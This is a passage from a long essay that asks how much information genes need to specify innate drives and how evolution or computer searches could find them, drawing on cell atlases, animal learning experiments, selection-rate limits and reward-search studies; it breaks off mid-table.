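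A test in primates may soon be possible. In November 2026, a consortium of more than 50 institutions released what Allen Institute's *mapping the basal ganglia* describes as the most detailed cell atlas of the basal ganglia yet. The basal ganglia include the striatum, which Chen and Macosko assign to learning, and the pallidum, which they assign to steering. If they are right, the pallidum should have more cell types for its size than the striatum. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) presents the project as a step towards an atlas of the whole primate brain, which would allow the same comparison for the hypothalamus and brainstem.

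### Switching the cells on

To show that some of these cells produce drives, Chen and Macosko cite stimulation experiments in rodents. In 2015, Oka and colleagues used light to activate one group of neurons in mice that had already drunk their fill, and the mice immediately started drinking again. Activating a different group made thirsty mice stop drinking. Other researchers have found cell types in the area postrema, part of the brainstem, that make an animal behave as if it were nauseous.

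The example closest to human social motives comes from Matthews and colleagues (2016), who activated dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a part of the brainstem, in mice. The mice became more interested in other mice, but they also avoided the place where they were stimulated. This is what one would expect if the neurons produced something like loneliness, which is unpleasant and makes an animal seek company.

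Two of Chen and Macosko's other examples give less support. Their source for air hunger is a study of sensory neurons in the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies are outside the brain. Their source for itch is a review that covers nerves in the body as well as the brain.

Even the better experiments don't match one drive to one type in the atlas. Matthews and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in a single small region, but Yao and colleagues found 22 clusters of dopamine neurons in that region and its surroundings. Loneliness may involve only one of those clusters or many. If it involves many, the number of clusters will be much larger than the number of drives.

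The human cases are more striking and harder to interpret. Parvizi and colleagues (2022) stimulated one patient near the ventromedial hypothalamus, and the patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear. In a case from 1999, doctors treating a woman for Parkinson's disease stimulated a point in her midbrain. She fell into despair within seconds and recovered soon after they switched the current off. Neither patient had been given a reason to feel this way, which suggests that a signal from deep in the brain can start a complex emotion without the thought that would normally cause it.

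But an electrode affects all the cells near its tip, along with any passing nerve fibres. Another patient experienced déjà vu when doctors stimulated the hypothalamus and the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. Déjà vu is a false sense of remembering, not an innate drive, so the current presumably affected memory circuits in the learning subsystem. Shame might also depend on learned material that the current activated. These cases fit Byrnes's view that shame starts in the steering subsystem, but they don't show that it has its own cell type.

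### What the count measures

The number of types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, the three groups centred on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain about 3,900 clusters but only 232 subclasses, and there is no biological reason to prefer one level for counting drives. Langlieb and colleagues kept dividing their cells until the groups no longer differed in at least three marker genes, so requiring two or four would have given a different total. They also arranged their neurons into 223 larger groups.

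Both teams found about 5,000 clusters, but they disagree about what the clusters are, so the similar totals are weaker support for that number than they seem. Yao and colleagues found 48 clusters that release the transmitter acetylcholine, while Langlieb and colleagues found 102. For dopamine, Yao and colleagues found 39 clusters in one midbrain subclass alone, while Langlieb and colleagues found 13 in the whole brain. The teams used different criteria for dividing cells and for deciding which transmitter a cluster releases.

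The finest divisions are also the least certain. When Yao and colleagues checked their groups by having a program reassign cells to them, its median accuracy was 98 per cent for subclasses but 87 per cent for the finer clusters. Langlieb and colleagues add that some clusters may not be permanent types. A neuron changes which genes it uses in response to experience, so the same cells might fall into different clusters if sampled at another time of day or after a stressful event.

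The comparison between regions depends much less on the level of classification than the totals do. The groups centred on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 74 per cent of the neuronal clusters and 74 per cent of the neuronal subclasses. At either level, most of the brain's neuronal variety is in the regions that Byrnes considers mainly innate.

But neural tissue can have many cell types for reasons other than motivation. Joshua Sanes describes an atlas of 130 cell types in the mouse retina, including about 45 types of ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. These cells detect things such as upward motion, and none of them makes an animal want anything. The retina has many types because it carries out many fixed computations. Some of the variety in the midbrain probably has the same explanation, since the superior colliculus also processes vision. Other cell types control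 breathing and swallowing, or release hormones. Nobody knows what fraction of the 3,900 clusters affects what an animal learns to want.

Marblestone imagined that one of the "really weird cells" in these regions might be for the spider flinch and another for predicting the taste of salt. David Anderson's laboratory looked for a similar match between cell type and behaviour in a small part of the mouse's ventromedial hypothalamus that controls fighting and mounting. In 2019 it reported 17 types among the area's roughly 4,000 neurons. Some types responded more to male intruders and others more to female ones, but very few were active during only one behaviour. Many types also contained neurons that sent their fibres to different places. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from wiring, under which neurons with the same molecular labels should make the same connections. The classification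 may have missed finer labels, or position and experience may partly determine the connections.

Recordings of brain activity also give reason for caution, because many neurons respond to different things depending on the situation, according to The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics*. Knowing a neuron's genetic type therefore isn't enough to tell us what it does, and one type could contribute to several drives. A single drive can also involve many types. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, the hormone that some obesity drugs imitate, and that these populations influence a wide range of behaviour.

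This may be why people who accept much the same biology describe it so differently. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) describes animals as having "a small set of wants" that controls a much larger cognitive system, which seems to contradict Chen and Macosko's high-dimensional reward function. But for hunger alone, an animal needs many kinds of cell to track its fat reserves, blood sugar and stomach contents and to weigh them against danger. A few wants could therefore require many cell types, which are what the atlases count.

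### From types to bits

Langlieb and colleagues looked for the smallest set of genes that distinguishes each cell type from all the others, and found one for 93 per cent of types, with a median of three genes. There are about 1.3 × 10¹² ways to choose three genes from 20,000, so specifying one set takes log₂(1.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 40 bits. Labelling 3,900 types in the genome might therefore take roughly 156,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes.

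An innate circuit also needs instructions about which cell types connect to which. Suppose each type connects to 100 others, an illustrative figure. Naming one type out of 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits, so a list of 100 takes 1,230 bits. Adding the 40-bit label brings this to 1,270 bits per type, or about 620 kilobytes for all 3,900 types. If only a tenth of the types are involved in drives, the total falls to 62 kilobytes, of which the labels take up 2.

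| | Labels only | Labels and 100 connections each |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the types matter for drives | 2 KB | 62 KB |
| All 3,900 types matter for drives | 20 KB | 620 KB |

Even the largest of these figures is less than 1 per cent of the 75 megabytes of constrained DNA. Byrnes's estimate of 250 kilobytes for the innate rewards falls within the range, but so would many other guesses, because the range is 300-fold. A calculation like this gives an order of magnitude at best, and only if it is first established how many cell types matter and how many connections each one has.

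The number of cell types could overstate how complex innate drives are, because related types share instructions. Yao and colleagues found that combinations of transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off, distinguish cell types throughout the brain. A new type can use existing factors in a new combination, so it needn't require an entirely new set of instructions. Researchers at the University of Michigan have found that they can study the neurons behind instinctive behaviour in fruit flies in groups, defined by shared structure and two sets of regulatory genes, instead of treating every type separately. If mammals are similar, 3,900 types might need far fewer than 3,900 separate descriptions.

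The estimate could also be too low. Forty bits are enough to identify a cell type in a finished brain, which Langlieb and colleagues wanted to do to help other scientists target particular cells, but building the cell may take many more. The calculation also ignores the strength of each connection and how a neuron responds to chemical signals from elsewhere. Langlieb and colleagues found that 81 per cent of types make at least one neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that neurons use as a signal, and that 92 per cent have receptors for more than three. Neuropeptides can act between cells that aren't directly connected, so even a complete wiring diagram would leave out some of what the genes specify.

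## What can genes set besides rewards?

Nausea and pain are both bad for a rat, but it learns different things from them. A rat that feels sick after drinking sweet water avoids the sweet taste, while a rat that gets an electric shock instead avoids the light or noise that came with the drink. The reward rules that nausea is bad and pain is bad don't explain why the rat connects each with a different kind of cue. Counting only reward rules would therefore leave out part of what genes contribute to an animal's likes and fears.

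Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking innateness*, divide what genes can supply to a developing brain into representations, architecture and timing. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, gives examples of each:

| What genes set | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The exact synapses that hold a piece of knowledge | The strength of each connection, fixed before training |
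| Architecture | Types of neuron, learning rules, number of layers, connections between regions and with the senses | The learning algorithm, number of layers, separate channels for input and output |
| Timing | When cells divide, when synapses grow and die back, when each sense develops | The order in which examples arrive, a learning rate that changes |

Innate representations would be the most direct way to fix a behaviour, but Elman and his co-authors think that genes rarely, if ever, specify knowledge in the cortex synapse by synapse. They argue this partly from an early version of the genomic bottleneck. Like Zador's version, it rules out only a genome that lists connections one by one. Their claim also covers only the cortex, so it allows for fixed circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes places the innate rewards.

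On this account, an outcome is innate if genes strongly constrain it in any of the three ways, "given the expected inputs from the environment". A preference could therefore be innate even if every animal has to learn it.

### Matching cues to consequences

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-sweetened water from a spout, and every lick set off a light and a noise. They made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. If tastes were simply easier to notice, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If illness were simply a stronger punishment, the ill rats would have avoided everything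 more.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked avoided pellets based on their size, while rats that became ill avoided them based on their taste.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that Garcia and Koelling's 1966 experiment had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of any new light or noise, regardless of what came before the illness or shock. In 1981, Miller and Domjan found that both effects exist, but that the effect of shock fades within five minutes and the effect of illness within six hours.

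In a stricter test, each rat met a single cue once, either a light or a taste, followed by illness or shock. A day later it received the other punishment, so every rat had experienced both. When the cue returned several days later, rats almost completely stopped drinking if the light had preceded shock or the taste had preceded illness. The other two pairings had no detectable effect.

Adult rats might have learned from earlier meals that stomach trouble follows food. To check, Domjan's group tested day-old pups. Their eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid a taste but not the cardboard, and shock made them avoid the cardboard but not the taste. Learning after birth is therefore an unlikely explanation. But fewer than a dozen papers report the full comparison, and five are from Domjan and his colleagues,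 so the experiment has less independent support than its fame suggests.

Researchers now know part of the wiring behind taste aversion in mice. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice drank grape Kool-Aid and half an hour later received an injection that made them ill. Mice that had never tasted the drink avoided it two days later, while mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water. Neurons in the hindbrain carry the illness signal to the central amygdala, where 34 per cent of neurons had responded to the new flavour. Those neurons had become much less active after the meal, but the illness signal reactivated them. The neurons most affected by the signal later responded more strongly to the flavour.

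Genes can build a pathway like this without information about Kool-Aid, because the pathway runs from one predictable place to another and the mouse's last meal determines which flavour becomes disgusting. But Zimmerman and colleagues didn't test lights or noises, so their results don't explain why Garcia's ill rats ignored those. The hindbrain neurons also have a role before illness begins. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that silencing them only while an animal tastes the food prevents the aversion from forming, though the researchers don't yet know why.

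Monkeys are similarly selective in what they learn from one another. Most rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory don't fear snakes, but they quickly learn to by watching a wild-reared monkey react to one with terror. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object this way. They filmed two frightened monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the film so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting either to smaller toy snakes or to silk flowers.

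Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either the snake film or the flower film in 12 sessions. Before and after, each monkey had to reach over toy snakes or flowers to get food. At first neither group hesitated. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake film took longer to reach and showed more signs of fear, while those that had watched the flower film reached as quickly as before. A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, found that monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about equally fast whether flowers or toy snakes signalled a reward, so the flowers were interesting enough to learn about.

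A list of innate rewards doesn't describe these monkeys well. If the list includes a rule that snakes are bad, the monkeys should have hesitated even before they saw the film. Without that rule, the list can't explain why they learned to fear snakes but not flowers. The film may have strengthened an innate reaction to snakes that had been too weak to slow their reaching. Whether or not they had such a reaction, their genes must supply some way of telling snake-like things from other things. An inherited readiness to learn a fear may therefore take about as much DNA as an inherited fear.

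### Where a newborn looks

Genes can also affect what a child learns by directing its attention. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe an experiment with 24 babies, tested on average 37 minutes after birth. An experimenter moved head-shaped boards slowly past each baby without knowing which picture the baby saw. The babies' eyes followed a simple drawing of a face through 48 degrees on average, compared with 40 for a face with scrambled features and 21 for a blank head.

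This result was puzzling because one-month-olds shown still pictures don't look at a face any longer than at a scrambled one. They start to prefer the face only at about two months. Johnson and colleagues then put older babies in a slowly rotating chair, so they had to keep turning to see the picture. Five-week-olds followed the face furthest, but ten-week-olds followed all the pictures about equally far. So the preference for following faces disappears at around the age when the preference for looking at them begins.

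Morton and Johnson concluded that infants have two separate mechanisms. CONSPEC is present at birth and turns the baby towards face-like patterns. It may contain no more than three high-contrast blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth, much like the brainstem detector that Byrnes describes. CONLERN learns what faces look like and, at about two months, starts to control where the baby looks. By then, CONSPEC has been turning the baby towards faces for weeks, which gives CONLERN examples to learn from.

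Newborns look at faces partly because of how the features are arranged, and not only because faces have the kinds of contrast newborns like. In 1987 Kleiner made a picture with the same mix of coarse and fine contrasts as a face, but arranged like a lattice. Newborns shown both pictures looked at the face 69 per cent of the time. But contrast still has a large effect. Morton and Johnson's own group found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted babies far more than a drawing of a face did.

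The babies might also have learned the preference very quickly, since even the youngest was a few minutes old. However, the staff in the original 1975 experiment wore partial masks, and among babies tested 20 to 126 minutes after birth, the older ones showed no stronger preference.

A baby that turns towards faces will get more practice with them than with other objects, even if seeing a face isn't rewarding. The experiments can't show whether the baby also enjoys seeing faces, so an innate reward for it remains possible.

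*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) uses a computer model to show how much can be learned from one crude visual cue. Infants learn to recognise hands within months, but hands are hard to pick out because they are small and change shape constantly. When Ullman and colleagues used three general methods to find important regions in their videos, fewer than 2 per cent of the regions each method selected contained a hand.

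They then gave the model a detector for what they call "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image touches a still patch and the still patch then moves or changes. The detector needs no concept of a hand or even of an object. But hands cause most such events in everyday life, and about 65 per cent of the patches it selected were hands. From there, learning went as follows:

1. The model trained a hand recogniser on the selected patches. The recogniser was right 97 per cent of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands, mostly ones that were gripping something.
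2. It tracked each hand it found for up to two seconds and so collected pictures of the hand in other shapes.
3. It learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms, so it could find hands whose shape it didn't recognise. These gave it more shapes, which in turn helped it to learn more postures.
4. After three rounds, it did almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.
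5. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it. Each time a mover event began, the model took a picture of the person's face and paired it with the direction from the face to the event. From these pairs it learned to judge where a new person was looking, almost as accurately as two human observers.

Learning all this took about 65 minutes of video. In this model, the mover detector guides learning only by selecting examples. It isn't a reward, because it doesn't make anything good or bad. What is learned could still affect what a child comes to care about, because a child who can see what someone is looking at is much more likely to learn what that person wants or disapproves of.

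The model had other help, including a ready-made face detector, a way of tracking movement and a built-in tendency to relate hands to faces. Ullman and colleagues chose these because infants seem to have similar abilities, but the model doesn't show that infants learn this way. Researchers could test its prediction that if a young monkey often saw a machine moving objects, parts of the monkey's brain that respond to hands would come to respond to the machine.

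### When learning happens

The idea of two mechanisms for faces came partly from Gabriel Horn's research on chicks, according to Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2015), in *The two-process theory of face processing*. Cannell's proxy matching, described earlier, relies on a detector for anything large that moves nearby. Horn and his colleagues found that chicks also have a more specific preference, which affects what they become attached to:

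1. A newly hatched chick will approach many conspicuous moving objects, even a red box.
2. Over the next day or so, it begins to prefer things with a head and neck. It doesn't need to have seen a hen, though it does need some general activity, such as time in a running wheel. A stuffed duck or polecat attracts it about as well as a stuffed hen.
3. The chick stays close to whatever it has approached, and an area of its forebrain learns what that thing looks like. Chicks with damage to this area no longer learn to recognise a particular object, but they still prefer a head and neck.
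4. As it grows attached to one object, the chick starts to avoid unfamiliar ones, which normally ends the critical period. A chick kept in the dark can become attached later than usual.

A computer model in *Rethinking innateness* also needed both a crude bias and a separate learning system to imprint on an object. Timing matters as much as either part. Two chicks with the same urge to stay close to something can end up following different things, one a hen and the other a box, because of what each saw in its first days. In 2012 Yamaguchi and colleagues found that thyroid hormone entering the brain opens the critical period for imprinting, and that injecting the hormone let chicks imprint even after the period had ended.

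Childhood may similarly affect whom people don't desire. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that children who grow up in close contact feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. Genes could produce this effect without encoding a concept of a sibling, because children who share a home are usually brothers and sisters.

The best-known evidence is from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages and found only 14 between members of the same group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. In Taiwan, Arthur Wolf studied marriages in which the husband's family had adopted the bride when she was a child. These couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults, especially if the bride had arrived before about age three.

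Both findings have other possible explanations. A kibbutz group contained few possible partners, and its members may have felt social pressure to marry outside it. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim, many remembered being attracted to members of their own group. In Taiwan, the families who gave up daughters were often poor, and some of the girls were badly treated. Poverty or bad treatment would not obviously matter most for girls adopted very young, so the effect of age is the best evidence for Westermarck's hypothesis. Early closeness probably reduces attraction, but the interviews suggest that it often doesn't create aversion.

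In mice, learning from company changes with age. Nardou and colleagues (2019) kept mice with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another, then let each mouse choose. Adolescent mice preferred the bedding they associated with company, most strongly at about six weeks old, but adult mice didn't. A single dose of MDMA restored the preference in adults. In 2023 the same laboratory reported that LSD, psilocybin, ketamine and ibogaine also restored it, and that the effect lasted a few days with ketamine and at least four weeks with ibogaine.

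If a drug can restore this learning, the adult brain must still have most of the necessary machinery. However, the experiment can't fully settle whether adult mice learn less from company or just find it less rewarding.

Drives change at puberty. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus release a signalling molecule called kisspeptin, which starts the hormonal changes that make sexual desire much stronger. In 2003 two teams found that some people who never went through puberty had mutations in the gene for kisspeptin's receptor. One faulty gene can therefore block a set of adult motives. But the gene doesn't contain a description of those motives, and the circuits that produce them depend on many other genes.

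A delay like this might also make Turner's addressing problem easier. A newborn has almost no concepts for a crude signal to attach to, but a twelve-year-old already knows a great deal about people. If a new drive responded to something simple, such as body shape, learned predictors could quickly link it to the child's existing rich concepts. This is speculative, but it is one reason the age at which a reward begins could matter as much as the reward itself.

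### Small settings with large effects

Choosing one day out of a thousand takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. If genes set separate opening and closing dates for learning in 100 areas of the brain, that would take 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is a thousandth of the 250 kilobytes estimated earlier for the innate rewards. Adding a connection between two known cell types also takes little information, about 25 bits to name both types. These figures leave out the machinery that puts the settings into effect, but much of it has other uses. For example, chicks need thyroid hormone for growth as well as for imprinting.

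Larger pieces of architecture can also take little information to specify. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested networks built from identical modules on memory tasks. Harder tasks needed more modules. When the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, the number of learned values grew with every module. When they instead trained a small second network to generate those connections, its size stayed nearly constant as the tasks got harder. The generated networks also withstood damage better when their modules were small. The small network still had to be trained on the tasks, so the study shows that compact instructions can describe such wiring but doesn't show how easily evolution could find them.

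People could therefore still inherit something compact, but the narrower claim that their values come almost entirely from a short list of rewards is weaker. Two species could have identical lists and still grow up wanting different things, if one became attached to its companions in the first three days of life and the other in the first three years. Byrnes could reply that these desires all still come indirectly from the reward function, because a chick that follows a box must find it rewarding to be near the box. That may be true, but no one could predict from the list alone whether the chick will follow a box or a hen.

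These settings can be short partly because the animal's normal surroundings supply the rest of the information, as they do for Cannell's proxies. A chick exposed only to a stuffed polecat in its first days may become attached to it.

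## If an evolved reward function is short, is it easy to find?

The opening and closing dates for 100 critical periods would take only 250 bytes to write down, but we can't infer from that how hard it is to find good dates. Similarly, a reward function can have a short description even if one has to test an enormous number of candidates before finding a good one.

Suppose a reward rule takes 300 bits, which would fit in 38 characters at 8 bits each. But there are 2³⁰⁰ rules of that length, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Suppose also that only one of them works, and that the only way to test a rule is to let an animal live by it. With ten billion animals in every generation, each with a different rule, trying them all would take about 2 × 10⁸⁰ generations.

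Even if human reward functions are short, engineers might not easily find any as good. But evolution did find reward functions that work, so its search can't have been blind.

### What makes the search feasible

Opening a lock with 300 on-off switches may take up to 2³⁰⁰ tries if the only feedback is whether it opens, but about 300 if a light comes on for each correct switch. Partial successes help evolution in the same way. An animal that flinches at half the dangerous spiders it meets is better off than one that flinches at none, so a crude rule can spread first and improve later.

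A search is also easier if many answers are acceptable. If one rule in a thousand is good enough, random guessing takes about a thousand tries on average, however long the rules are. For example, a fear of heights is good enough if it usually keeps an animal away from the edge.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, considers a new sense organ or a new way of evading predators that takes 40 bits to specify and gives an animal 20 per cent more offspring. The chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck is about one in 10¹². But suppose the innovation can evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each giving 2 per cent more offspring. About one individual in 16 will have the first stage by luck, and it will spread to half the population in some 130 generations. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, plus the wait for useful variants to appear, which Worden leaves out.

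Gradual improvement can also get stuck. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extremes of a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and keeps single-letter changes that raise fitness. If each letter's effect is independent of the others, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of the letters. If every letter's effect depends on all the others, a population with a genome of 5 million letters stops after about 17 changes, with nearly all of the genome still random, because any further single change would lower fitness.

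That second population would badly mislead a biologist looking for constraint, because every position would seem to matter even though selection had shaped only 17 of them. The 75 megabytes of constrained human DNA may therefore contain much less than 75 megabytes of information from selection.

Reward functions probably fall between the two extremes. A fear of heights is useful whether or not an animal likes salt, so evolution could improve the two separately. But hunger and thirst compete for an animal's time, so the best strength for one depends on the strength of the other.

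### How evolution scores a reward

Natural selection acts on a reward function only through the number of descendants an animal leaves, which depends on what the animal learns and does. An animal that enjoys poisonous berries will probably leave fewer offspring, so its taste for the berries will become rarer. Biological theories of reward often start from drives and set points, such as a target body temperature. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, these theories leave the origin of the drives and set points to evolution.

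This kind of test has the great advantage of taking place in the real environment. A drive that leads to disaster tends to disappear, even if nobody could have predicted the disaster. The test also runs on a whole population at once and repeats over many generations.

Natural selection is a slow and noisy way to search for a reward function. Each test lasts an animal's lifetime and produces little more than a count of offspring, which doesn't show which of the animal's drives helped. The count also depends on luck, since an animal with excellent drives may drown in a flood.

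### How much can selection learn in a generation?

Selection gains information only when some individuals leave more offspring than others. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* explains the limit with a couple that has 16 offspring. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 will reproduce on average. Halving 16 three times gives two, so selection can contribute at most 3 bits, shared among all the genes under selection.

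The geneticist Motoo Kimura made a similar argument decades earlier in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He showed that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. His estimate of that loss gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that animals might have gained 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

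In 1995 Worden derived that a population can gain at most log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple. With four offspring per couple, the limit is 1 bit. Worden counts only information that shows in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a population gains 1 bit if it starts with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and ends with only blue-eyed ones.

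The physicist David MacKay disputed this limit in 1999. In MacKay's model, each of G positions in the genome adds a little to fitness, and a population that reproduces sexually can gain around √G bits per generation, or 10,000 bits if G is 10⁸. Worden replied that the effects of real genes don't add up like this, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit that helps explain the disagreement. The information gained per generation, averaged over the possible courses of evolution, is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures, in bits, how much individuals differ in fitness. This limit can be up to N times higher than Kimura's or Worden's, but a population can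 approach it only if selection on each position is weak.

Strong selection is inefficient because much of its effect is to speed a variant's spread, which doesn't change the final outcome. Weak selection improves each variant's chances only slightly, but small improvements at thousands of positions can add up. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection maintained about 0.09 bits at each of 1,000 positions, or 88 bits in all. Fitness effects in this simulation multiplied instead of adding, which Worden considers the minimum for a realistic model. But no single position could reduce fitness to zero, as a failed enzyme might.

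For a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the formula gives a maximum of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a population could accumulate a tenth of the human genome's information capacity in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

We can use these rates to estimate how much information the human line has gained since it split from the chimpanzee line. If the split was 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations. We also assume that 1 per cent of the gain went into rewards. Worden supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of all gains go into the nervous system, and we guess that a tenth of that goes into rewards.

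| Basis for the rate | Bits per generation | Total gain | 1% for rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with ten stages | 0.03 | 7,200 bits (0.9 KB) | 72 bits |
| Kimura's 1961 estimate | 0.29 | 70,000 bits (9 KB) | 700 bits |
| 1995 limit, four offspring per couple | 1 | 240,000 bits (30 KB) | 2,400 bits |
| 2022 limit, population of 10,000 | 600 | 144 million bits (18 MB) | 1.4 million bits |

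At Kimura's rate, the human line could have gained about two reward rules of 300 bits. Each would have taken some 100,000 generations, which is slow but far less than 10⁸⁰. At the lowest rate, the line could not have gained even one such rule, and at the highest it could have gained almost 5,000. Because the rates span a 20,000-fold range, we can't use the table to estimate how many new drives people have.

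It does suggest that most human drives are older than the split. Even the highest figure for rewards is less than the 2 million bits (250 kilobytes) estimated earlier for the whole innate reward function. Similarly, Worden thinks people share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits.

This fits Sutskever's suggestion that recent social desires must have been easy to evolve, perhaps through small changes to older drives.

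### The first computer searches

Computer experiments can search for rewards much faster than evolution can, because a simulated lifetime may last only seconds. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that each inherited their own standards for judging situations and learned from those judgments. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* as early work close to their own aims, but say it lacked a theoretical framework.

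They supplied one by defining an optimal reward function. A researcher chooses a learner, a set of environments and a fitness measure, F. The learner lives in one of the environments with reward function r, and h is everything that happens there. The optimal r is the one with the highest average F(h). The learner tries to get as much reward as it can, and the researcher uses F only to compare reward functions.

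In their hungry-thirsty task, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a 36-square grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and fitness is the number of steps the animal spends without hunger. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After drinking, the animal has a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

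Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The obvious choice, a reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one they found was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the animal is thirsty, although thirst doesn't count in the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the animal didn't eat often enough.

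Given unlimited time, this kind of learner would find the best behaviour for whatever rewards it had, so rewarding fitness itself would be enough. A lifetime of 75,000 steps is too short for that. The thirst penalty builds in the fact that drinking helps, which is true in every version of the task, so the animal has to learn only where the water is.

The best choice of rewards also depends on how the learner works. This one starts by estimating that every action will bring roughly zero reward. If each hungry step brings a small penalty, its estimates for the actions it has tried soon fall below those for the actions it hasn't, so it explores. The obvious reward function never gives a negative reward, and Singh and colleagues think this may be why it failed. A learner that started with lower estimates might not explore under the same small penalties, so it could need different rewards.

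A second experiment, which tested 54,000 reward functions, produced something like play. The animal had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function still made opening them attractive, so animals practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared, although nobody had designed a drive to play.

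Picking one of 3,240 reward functions takes only 12 bits, but testing all of them for one lifetime each takes 243 million steps in total, and the researchers had to average over many lifetimes. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of settings. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) reports a search through 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments. One more setting with seven possible values would have made that search about seven times longer.

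Most researchers therefore use searches that learn from earlier results. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), some calculate which small change to the reward would improve performance, while Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) evolved rewards based on the points in a game.

### A searched reward meets a shortcut

A search can find rewards that also help with a new task, as Metoyer (2026) showed in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The reward function has four needs, which an agent relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door. Each need has three numbers, which set how much it matters, how much each event relieves it, and how fast it returns. The agent gets a reward when its needs fall and another for completing the task.

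Metoyer searched for values for these 12 numbers in two ways, with 120 candidates each. One method drew candidates at random, and the other, CMA-ES, used the scores of earlier candidates to generate new ones. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate on two small grid tasks that involve a key and a locked door, then retested the best few and kept one reward function from each method. In total, this took 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each, or roughly 3 billion steps.

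The final test added a third task that was not used in the search. In it, the agent has to open a side room to get a key and then unlock another door. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, for 20 agents per entry.

| Reward function | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
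| Added bonus for novelty | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| From random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| From CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

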